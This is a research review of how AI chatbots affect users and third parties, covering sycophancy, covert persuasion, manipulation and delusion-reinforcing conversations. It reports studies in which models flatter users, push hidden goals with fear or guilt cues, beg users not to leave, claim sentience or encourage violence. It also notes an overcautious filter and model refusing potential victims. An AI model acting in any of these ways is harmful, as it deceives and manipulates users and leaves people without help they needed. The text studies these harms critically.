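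Researchers also dispute which humans to compare the models with. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the study's method in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). In their reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had used the judgements of strangers with no stake in the conflict, and they leave open whether people close to the user would side with the user more often or less. If the user would otherwise have asked a loyal best friend, the chatbot's partiality may have made no difference to the third party.

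Cheng and colleagues tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, and some newer models are less sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which users asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users disputed Claude's answers more often in conversations about relationships than in those on other subjects, and Claude was more sycophantic when challenged. Anthropic used these patterns to train a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, which in tests was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. The company does not attribute the whole improvement to this training, because other things also changed between the two models. It also can't tell from transcripts what users did afterward.

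### What partners report

Few researchers have asked people how someone else's use of AI affects them. Wang and Luppi (2026) come closest in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, which analyses 131 public posts, videos and articles about people using AI to write or interpret messages between romantic partners. Of these, 26 were accounts by the partner on the receiving end. One wife found that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. Another partner had confided in someone whose replies turned out to be AI-generated, and felt "tricked and betrayed". A man whose girlfriend kept consulting ChatGPT about their relationship said he felt "ambushed" by a robot's opinions during arguments.

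Wang and Luppi call this arrangement a covert triad, in which one partner thinks two people are talking, while the other knows an AI is helping to shape what they say. They don't count spell-checking, because the AI has to interpret something, such as what the partner meant or what to say in return. The wife was distressed only once she found out. But if she had forgiven her husband because she thought he had struggled to find the words, he had already misled her about something she cared about.

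Negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones in these accounts, though Wang and Luppi had searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which are likely to turn up complaints. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but she decided it showed he cared, and it led to some difficult conversations they had needed to have. Users themselves were more positive in the interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), though their partners and parents might have answered differently. About half said AI advice had made little or no difference to their relationships, and others said it had helped, for instance by explaining another person's point of view.

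The partner is better off when both people use the AI together. Wang and Luppi describe a couple who kept having the same argument about chores and asked ChatGPT's voice mode to "translate" each side to the other. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples who shared one chatbot often described it as a neutral facilitator that eased disagreements. Both partners could hear and correct what it said, which a partner cannot do if the user consults it alone.

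### Attention withdrawn from family and friends

The man's brother may have lost out even if no one criticized him. The earlier studies of displacement measured users' loneliness and social contact, so they show at most that some users saw less of other people, not how those people were affected. The evidence that users withdraw is also mixed. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people with a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with others. A change like that would not mean fewer visits for a brother, though he might find them less warm.

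Even when a user does withdraw, the chatbot may not be the reason. One woman interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* held a marriage ceremony with her AI partner and avoided wearing the ring when her husband was at home. He may well have lost affection or honesty he thought he had. But she had first asked the chatbot for workout advice, then talked to it about her unhappy marriage, and the romance grew out of those conversations. Since the marriage was already unhappy, her husband might have lost her attention anyway.

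It also matters whether the third party had a claim to the user's attention. Adults are generally free to see less of a brother, and a hobby such as golf might lead a man to neglect his family just as much. But a parent owes a young child care. If a father talks to a companion chatbot while his daughter goes without supper, she is worse off and he has failed in a duty to her. The company could share responsibility if it designed the product to make stopping difficult, but one could not conclude that from the father's neglect alone.

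### AI as an instrument against someone

The victim is easiest to identify when a user deliberately uses AI to harm someone. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI in California. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and that he used it to produce false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). He allegedly sent these to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. A judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

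If the allegations are true, the plaintiff suffered serious harm without using the system, and the man who stalked her bears the most obvious responsibility. Her case against OpenAI is that the chatbot strengthened the beliefs he was acting on and let him produce authoritative-looking documents faster than he could have alone, and that the company ignored repeated warnings. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026), calls the chatbot's responses "a direct causal factor". That conclusion is premature, because the entry summarises a lawsuit and the delusions may have begun before the conversations.

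Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, built a benchmark to test whether AI agents will help people manipulate others. Manipulators and their victims ask about the same things. For example, one person may want to keep somebody emotionally hooked, while another wants to know how to set limits with someone who messages constantly. An agent that refuses both fails the second person, so the benchmark has 55 prompts from would-be manipulators and 55 from people who may be their targets. An AI judge recorded whether each reply gave harmful help, whether it gave protective guidance, and whether it was a refusal.

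The agent ran on Llama 3.2, a small model suited to a personal computer, with simulated tools and no internet access.

| Safeguard | Harmful help to would-be manipulators |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A general instruction to be safe | 60% |
| A filter specific to relationship harm | 0% |

Without a safeguard, only one of the 55 replies to potential victims was harmful. The general instruction often softened a reply's wording but left its manipulative aim intact.

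The filter blocks replies that the judge rates as harmful, and the same judge then scores the results, so it was almost bound to find no harmful help after filtering. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also found none, which is better evidence. But when three people independently labelled 60 of the agent's replies for harm, their agreement was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, too low to support even tentative conclusions.

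Tan and colleagues report that the filter preserved protective answers to victims. This result was almost guaranteed in the main test, because the researchers told the filter which prompts came from manipulators and it ignored the rest. The overall share of protective replies rose from 43% to 77%, but victims got no extra help. The increase came entirely from the refusals sent to manipulators, which also recommended respectful communication.

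A fairer test removed the labels and applied the filter to every reply. The filter blocked 38 replies to manipulators and one to a potential victim, who had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to claim that nobody else understood them. The agent had correctly recognised the isolating language, but the filter blocked its answer for discussing it. One wrong block in 55 is a low rate, though the person blocked may be the one who most needed an answer. The underlying model could also be overcautious without the filter. In a further test with 20 longer conversations from the victim's side, half of its responses included a refusal, some alongside useful advice.

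These figures measure the potential for harm, since nobody was actually manipulated. They also come from a small model run on a personal computer, which is a poor guide to commercial assistants. The benchmark sorts users by role in advance, which nobody can do reliably in real life. A stalker who sincerely believes that his former partner abused him will ask the same questions as a victim. An agent that supports him may then validate his beliefs as a sycophantic adviser would, but for a more dangerous user.

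### When a user leaves after AI advice

A harder case involves no malice. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her partner, it encourages her to go, and she does. Her partner is then miserable for a year. People do ask chatbots such questions. *Chat, Should I Leave Him?* (Tseng and Liang, 2026) draws on 90 prompts collected from 25 people who use AI for advice on sex, dating and relationships.

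The break-up may have harmed him on the counterfactual account. But Smuha counts only wrongful setbacks as harms, and nobody has a right to another adult's continued love. His misery therefore gives him no complaint against her or whoever advised her, whether a chatbot or her sister.

We would at least need to know that the chatbot's advice affected her decision to leave before attributing his loss to it. She may have been planning to leave for months and wanted someone to agree. Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

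Advice can influence a decision and still leave the choice with the user. Suppose a user describes her relationship accurately, a chatbot asks what she wants from it, and she realises that she has been unhappy for years and leaves her partner. The conversation was one cause of her leaving, but she left for her own reasons and with a fair picture of her situation. Blaming the software would treat her as unable to make up her own mind. If her partner had been violent, the advice did what good advice should, however much he suffered.

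Suppose a user is unsure about leaving her partner and plans to talk to him first, but a chatbot tells her that he is "definitely gaslighting" her. Anthropic uses this as an example of a verdict that a one-sided account cannot support. She believes it and leaves without talking to him. He had no right to make her stay, but he did have a claim not to be falsely accused, and he never got the chance to answer. She shares the responsibility because she made the choice. But part of his loss is fairly attributable to the chatbot, and to the company if it knew that its model gave such verdicts. The attribution would be stronger if the chatbot had exploited her fears to keep her talking.

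One way to separate these cases is to ask whether she would still leave if she learned that the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone who tells it such a story. If she would, the decision is hers. If she would want to go back and hear his side, the advice had more influence on the decision. Her answer may be unreliable a year later, when she has a new flat and good reason to think she chose well.

If an ethics board allowed it, a trial could randomly assign people in troubled relationships to receive sycophantic or neutral advice and count how many separated. A higher rate in the sycophantic group would show that sycophantic advice causes some couples to separate. The researchers would still have to ask both partners how they were doing, since some relationships may have been bad for both of them.

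## Manipulation

Manipulation is influence that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. For example, a chatbot manipulates someone when it uses her fears to keep her talking. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes two ways this can happen. A system may exploit biases and mental shortcuts, such as the urge to act quickly when something seems scarce, or it may misrepresent the information a person needs to make a decision.

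### How manipulation differs from other influence

Suppose a user's subscription to a companion app is about to expire. The chatbot could influence her decision to renew in several ways.

| Influence | How it works | What the chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers facts and reasons that the person can examine | List what the subscription costs and includes |
| Manipulation | Circumvents or degrades the person's reasoning | Wait until she is upset late at night, then remind her how lonely she was before she joined |
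| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | Tell her, falsely, that the price will double tomorrow |
| Coercion | Removes the acceptable alternatives | Lock away a year of conversations until she pays |
| Nudging | Changes how the options are arranged | Show her a form with the renewal box already ticked |

Akbulut et al. and Carroll et al. both treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also rely entirely on true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about real recent crashes. Coercion differs from manipulation because it leaves the victim's reasoning intact. A user coerced into paying to get her conversations back may be making the most sensible choice she has left.

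Nudges are harder to classify. Registrations rise sharply when organ donation forms make people donors unless they opt out, because most people leave a default alone. Nobody has lied or removed an option, but the change works through inertia rather than reasons. Some emotional appeals also bypass argument without seeming manipulative. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic images of the dangers of smoking, which give a smoker no new information but don't seem manipulative, perhaps because they help the smoker give a known danger the weight it deserves. An emotional appeal is more suspect when it makes someone weigh the facts less accurately, as the late-night reminder probably does.

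### Four disputed conditions

Carroll and colleagues group the other conditions that writers have proposed for manipulation under four headings: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to maximise the time users spend with it, and lonely users stay longer. The chatbot then has an incentive to make users lonelier, because its replies can affect their loneliness and therefore its reward. Researchers can map these effects in a causal influence diagram. Incentives are more useful for preventing manipulation than for defining it, because a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and a system without one can still manipulate people. For example, an untrained system that produces random output could manipulate somebody by chance, though this is very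 unlikely.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how that behaviour will serve some objective, so intent in their sense does not require a mind. Requiring intent for manipulation would exclude accidents, such as a single odd reply that happens to frighten someone, but there is no agreed way to measure intent in a language model. Baron, a philosopher they cite, sets a lower standard for human manipulators, who need only intend some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. A company that rewards long conversations and never checks how its chatbot prolongs them could meet that standard even if the model plans nothing.

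Although preventing harm is the main reason to care about manipulation, it is better to leave harm out of the definition, as with overreliance, and investigate how often manipulation leads to harm. A harm condition would exclude manipulation that benefits people, and people would have to judge which changes in belief are bad before they could call an influence manipulative.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. They argue that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

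Manipulation can be open. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot answered some users' goodbyes with "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The message is plainly meant to keep the user from leaving. A user who still wants to leave has not been persuaded, and she has not been coerced, because she can still close the app. The message manipulates her by appealing to her sense of obligation towards software that quite possibly cannot miss her.

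A defender of the covertness condition could reply that part of the influence is still hidden, since the message does not mention that the company earns more when she stays. But most advertisements would then be covert too, and telling her about the company's revenue would not make the plea any fairer. Carroll and colleagues themselves find it unclear what a person must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert. Hidden influence may be harder to resist, which is a reason to worry about covert manipulation in particular but does not show that all manipulation is covert.

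### Whether a failed attempt harms anyone

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by a manipulative attempt itself. In their view every such attempt involves process harm, even if it fails, because it does not respect the person's ability to deliberate and decide. Outcome harm is the detrimental change in belief, behaviour or welfare that an influence produces, so a manipulative attempt can cause it only by succeeding.

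Suppose the man with the companion chatbot says goodnight, the chatbot begs him to stay, and he laughs and goes to bed. On the counterfactual account, he is not harmed, because his life goes as well as it would have without the plea. On Smuha's definition, which counts breaches of rights as harm, the attempt harms him if he has a right not to be manipulated.

A failed attempt at manipulation can be a wrong, and it is evidence of a hazard, since the next attempt may succeed. But it has had no adverse effect, so "process harm" is a misleading name for it, though such attempts still matter. Similarly, a burglar who tries a front door and finds it locked has wronged the family inside, and the law may punish him for it. But nothing is missing, and if the family never finds out, it would be strange to say that he had harmed them.

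The comparison with burglary also shows why intent matters, since a burglar chooses to try the door. If a chatbot's plea came from imitating a novel, and the company had taken reasonable care, then the man's case involves only a hazard, and it is hard to say who wronged him.

Few attempts at manipulation fail completely. A user who resists may still suffer small outcome harms, such as annoyance, a few lost minutes, or greater wariness of a service that helps her. Manipulation can also cause process harm without any obvious outcome harm. If a chatbot shames a smoker into quitting, it bypasses his judgement but leaves him healthier.

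The EU's ban on manipulative AI practices applies only to those that cause significant harm or are likely to, but Akbulut and colleagues give two reasons to measure process harm. First, before releasing a model, a developer can observe how often it attempts manipulation but not what will happen to its users. Second, attempts might predict outcomes, in which case counting them would be an easy way to get early warning of harm. Their experiments tested whether attempts do predict outcomes.

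### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). The 10,101 participants began by giving their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, while the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, for at least five turns. Both the cards and the model favoured one side.

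The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as getting the participant to support a policy. Under explicit steering, the researchers told it to pursue that goal with specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the goal without telling it to use such cues, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

In the policy experiments, people considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, typically a stronger one with more side effects and a gentler one.

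The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the favoured side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, and as flipped if someone crossed the midpoint to the favoured side. They also offered participants a chance to commit in principle, such as by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and a chance to give up or risk some of their bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

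| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
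| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The study reports these effects as odds ratios, which can make them sound larger than they are. In finance, 327 people flipped under explicit steering and 175 did not, odds of about 1.87 to 1. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, or about 0.54 to 1. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, although the share who flipped did not quite double. The largest odds ratio was 4.76, for strengthened beliefs in finance. For flipped beliefs about policy, the ratios were 2.10 with explicit steering and 1.83 without it.

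The model had little effect in the health domain. Compared with the cards, the explicitly steered model flipped more beliefs (an odds ratio of 1.42), but the non-explicitly steered model strengthened fewer (0.73). Participants found the model more repetitive and less helpful in health than in the other domains, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

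Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more willing to sign up or pay in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. A company that tested its model only on Americans could therefore be badly wrong about the model's effects elsewhere.

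A conversation can explain an investment better than a card can, and the outcome measures count every change of mind, including those caused by a good argument. The gap between the model and the cards therefore does not measure manipulation. Comparing explicit with non-explicit steering is more informative because both groups talked to the same model. These groups differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health.

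None of these changes was clearly harmful either. The fund was fictional, so nobody lost money on it, and the researchers could not ethically have caused anyone a serious loss. The experiments show that a model can change people's minds and sometimes their actions, which is necessary but not sufficient for outcome harm.

### Tests that count manipulative cues

To measure attempts, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model read the policy conversations and look for eight cues:

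- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning the user against an out-group ("othering and maligning")
- raising doubts about people or institutions around the user
- raising doubts about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of responses when told to manipulate (explicit steering) and in 8.8% when not told to (non-explicit steering). The two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes, so the additional cues did not make the model noticeably more effective.

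People changed their beliefs less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that maligned an out-group or raised doubts about people and institutions. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting, which could make guilt look ineffective or counterproductive even if it helped a little. Researchers would have to assign these cues at random to determine their effects.

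Counting manipulative cues measures how often a model attempts manipulation, which matters if an attempt is wrong in itself. But the count can't be used to tell which of two models changes more minds. A developer could halve its model's score by removing appeals to guilt while keeping the cues that work best.

Even the counts are uncertain, partly because people can disagree about whether a reply contains a tactic such as an appeal to guilt. The automated judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones. When experts labelled a few of the difficult cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, not far above chance, and their agreement with laypeople was slightly below chance.

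Another limitation of benchmarks for manipulative design is that they involve no real users, so they cannot show whether the behaviour would manipulate anyone. Akbulut and colleagues review several, including DarkBench, which tests models for patterns such as flattery and attempts to retain the user. These benchmarks are inexpensive to run and make it easy to compare models under the same conditions.

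*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could recognise harmful replies drawn from 401 examples. On average, the models correctly identified about 84% of the replies involving physical harm, but only about 71% of those that undermined a person's autonomy. This suggests that models of that generation would have been poor at monitoring for manipulation. It doesn't show how often they manipulated people themselves, since a model can recognise a guilt trip in someone else's text and still produce one.

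### Whether hidden influence is stronger

Hidden influence worries people partly because they cannot resist what they do not notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but a company that gave its chatbot a subtler instruction might influence them without their noticing.

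Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion with a chatbot they built. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota first used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

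Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The one open conversation moved support by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the stealth effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was just significant, and the open effect was 0.36.

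This is strong evidence that a company would struggle to change opinions quietly through occasional remarks. It is much weaker evidence that hiding an influence weakens it, because the two treatments differed in several other ways. Only 60% of the stealth group had a conversation that touched on basic income, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the app. In those conversations, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants in the open group answered the questions immediately afterwards, while many in the stealth group had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier.

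Velez and colleagues tried to correct for some of this by estimating the effect on people who actually received the hidden arguments. It was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open effect. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received more of these arguments but did not change their minds more. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours of the study, the estimate was about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect may therefore fade quickly, though these people were not a random group.

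A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to isolating secrecy. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they had secretly told to present it favorably to half of them. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Concealed persuasion can therefore work reasonably well when the conversation is about the right subject. But the topic and questions were different, so we cannot say whether openness would have made the chatbot more or less persuasive.

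The secrecy was also imperfect, since people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as other participants did. If a company made its chatbot push harder, it would probably persuade more people but lose more users.

Whether the stealth chatbot manipulated anyone is debatable. It may have given a user a good argument for basic income. But it concealed that it had been instructed to argue one side, which the user needed to know to decide how far to rely on it. On that ground the influence was manipulative, even though it had very little effect.

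Open persuasion, by contrast, can be very effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On a 100-point scale, the models changed people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments that AI models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

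The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters the researchers had coached. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information.

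This makes it harder to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues hold that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes cannot scrutinise them all, and false claims seem to be as persuasive as true ones. A detailed answer is not always manipulative, since a list of accurate facts can leave a person better informed. The case for calling a detailed answer manipulative is stronger if a company knows that the number of claims overwhelms people's judgement and uses that many for that reason.

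A large influence can also be harmless. In another experiment, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, a model increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional fundraisers increased them by 6.6 pence. It would be hard to argue that donating the extra 15 pence harmed the donors.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The 21-point shift that Velez and colleagues measured straight after a conversation might well shrink similarly. Both studies also paid people to have the persuasive conversations, which few users would seek out on their own.

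### Farewells on companion apps

Companion apps can try to manipulate a user at the end of any conversation, whatever the topic. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said an explicit goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations on three chatbots, and more often in longer conversations. The software can use a goodbye to detect that a user is about to leave, which is when the company has the most to gain from delaying her.

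To see how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers classified each reply.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
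| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included saying that the chatbot would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint, as in "Grabs you by the arm". Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so a company can evidently build a companion without them. The figures describe the apps in 2025 and come from very short conversations with simulated new users, so an established user might receive different replies.

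The researchers then tested whether these tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and they randomly varied its reply. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
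| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect ("I need you!") | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. Hinting that there was something left to say kept them about six times as long and drew roughly 16 times as many messages. These multiples are large because hardly anyone replied to a neutral farewell, and even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

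Those extra messages did not always show interest. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied at least once, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. Statistical analysis linked the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. A guilt appeal can apparently delay people without making them feel guilty. People were not staying for enjoyment, which supports calling the tactics manipulative.

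The needy message worked despite being obvious, but subtler messages have advantages for a company. In a further experiment with 1,137 people, the needy and restraining replies made participants much more inclined to stop using the app. Hinting that there was something left to say did not have this effect, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. This hint was the most effective tactic and one of the least resented. Recognising a tactic seems to offer some protection. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which describes the same research, reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to keep talking out of curiosity.

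A delay of a minute is a very small outcome harm, if it is one at all. If the man's chatbot had used its most effective line every night for eight months, and the line had never lost its effect, the extra 82 seconds or so a night would have added up to about five and a half hours. That alone would hardly explain why he lost his brother. The experiment does not rule out a larger effect, since its participants had only just started using the chatbot and had to stop after ten minutes. Pleas from a chatbot he had used for months might keep him much longer, or he might learn to ignore them. A company could find out by removing these pleas for a random half of its regular users and comparing how much time the two groups spent on the app over the following months.

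## Immersion and gradual change in beliefs and feelings

Immersion is absorption in an AI conversation, a fiction or a virtual setting that weakens a person's contact with outside checks on their beliefs and feelings. For example, someone who enjoys spending evenings with a companion chatbot may lose track of time, and eventually of what other people think, even if the chatbot never urges them to stay. Immersion is much less settled as a category of harm than manipulation. Researchers have competing definitions of manipulation and experiments to measure it, whereas "immersion" covers several experiences that different groups of researchers study under different names. Neither Citron and Solove's seven headings nor the nine harm types of Abercrombie and colleagues include it.

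The word has at least three senses:

- **Absorption in role-play.** A user and a chatbot act out a story, and the user becomes deeply involved in its characters.
- **Mutual reinforcement.** Over a long conversation, the user and the model keep confirming each other's beliefs, and nobody else gets to dispute them.
- **Presence in a virtual setting.** Someone who controls an avatar, often through a headset, feels that what happens to the avatar is happening to them.

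Each kind of immersion can occur without the others. For example, a user can become convinced of a false theory of physics without any story or headset. All three are better treated as hazards than as harms, because people often become absorbed in novels without being harmed.

### Why knowing that a character is artificial may not prevent attachment

Players of live role-playing games, who act out their characters in person, call it "bleed" when a character's feelings carry over into their own lives. *"YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!" Affirmative Narration as Interactional Strategy* (2026) applies the term to chatbots. Bleed can be pleasant when the character's feelings are, but negative feelings can be confusing and harmful, so live games have safety protocols to protect players. The paper's example is the journalist Kevin Roose, who was deeply unsettled after encouraging Microsoft's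 Bing chatbot to develop a story about AI destroying humanity, a reaction that did not require him to believe Bing was sentient.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) provide more direct evidence in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, used a language model to identify those probably written by teenagers, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it was not real. Another sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Others noticed their personalities shifting towards the characters they played, in one case further than the user was comfortable with.

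Namvarpour and colleagues attribute this kind of attachment to three features of companion chatbots. The chatbot responds to what the user has just said, its memory of earlier conversations gives them a shared past, and its stable voice and personality make it seem that somebody is there. Users can become attached in this way while knowing what the chatbot is, just as people cry at films while knowing the actors are unhurt. Correcting a false belief about the chatbot removes only the feelings that depended on that belief.

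Ifländer and colleagues therefore doubt that telling users they are talking to a machine will protect them. They cite research in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after being told otherwise. This is weak support, because those people had not accepted the disclosure. The teenager who felt guilty despite accepting that the chatbot was a machine is a better example.

These posts show that knowledge sometimes fails to prevent attachment, but not how often. The search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, and nobody verified the writers' ages. The posts also describe benefits. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat and found it less awkward than with a person. Another practised romantic conversations with an AI and then had the confidence to confess to a crush.

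### Conversations that reinforce delusions

The best-known data on mutual reinforcement come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from only 19 users, or about 20,600 messages per user. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations must supply much of the material. Other writers sometimes misstate the study's size, as when Ifländer and colleagues refer at one point to "over 391,000 conversations" rather than messages.

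Moore and colleagues recruited people who believed chatbots had harmed them psychologically, many through a support group and some through journalists who had covered their cases. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. About half of the remaining users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

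The researchers drew up 28 codes to classify what users and chatbots said, and used a language model to apply them to every message. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it within three messages were about 7.4 times the usual level.

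Two of the researchers checked by hand every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, then looked at how the chatbots responded.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

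The paper is inconsistent in places. It reports encouragement of violence as 17% in one passage and a third in another, perhaps through confusion with the 16.7% for discouragement. It also reports that 15 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and elsewhere that all 19 did. The coding is uncertain too. On a sample of 560 messages, the model matched the majority of human coders 77.9% of the time, but agreement on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was barely better than chance.

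A sample selected like this can show that such conversations happen and what they look like. Like Chandra's survey of people with bad experiences, it can't show how common they are. It also can't show what sets these conversations apart, because the researchers had no logs from contented users, whom chatbots may have flattered just as much. Messages of romantic interest were followed by conversations more than twice as long as otherwise expected, but a user who is already absorbed may be more likely both to declare love and to keep talking.

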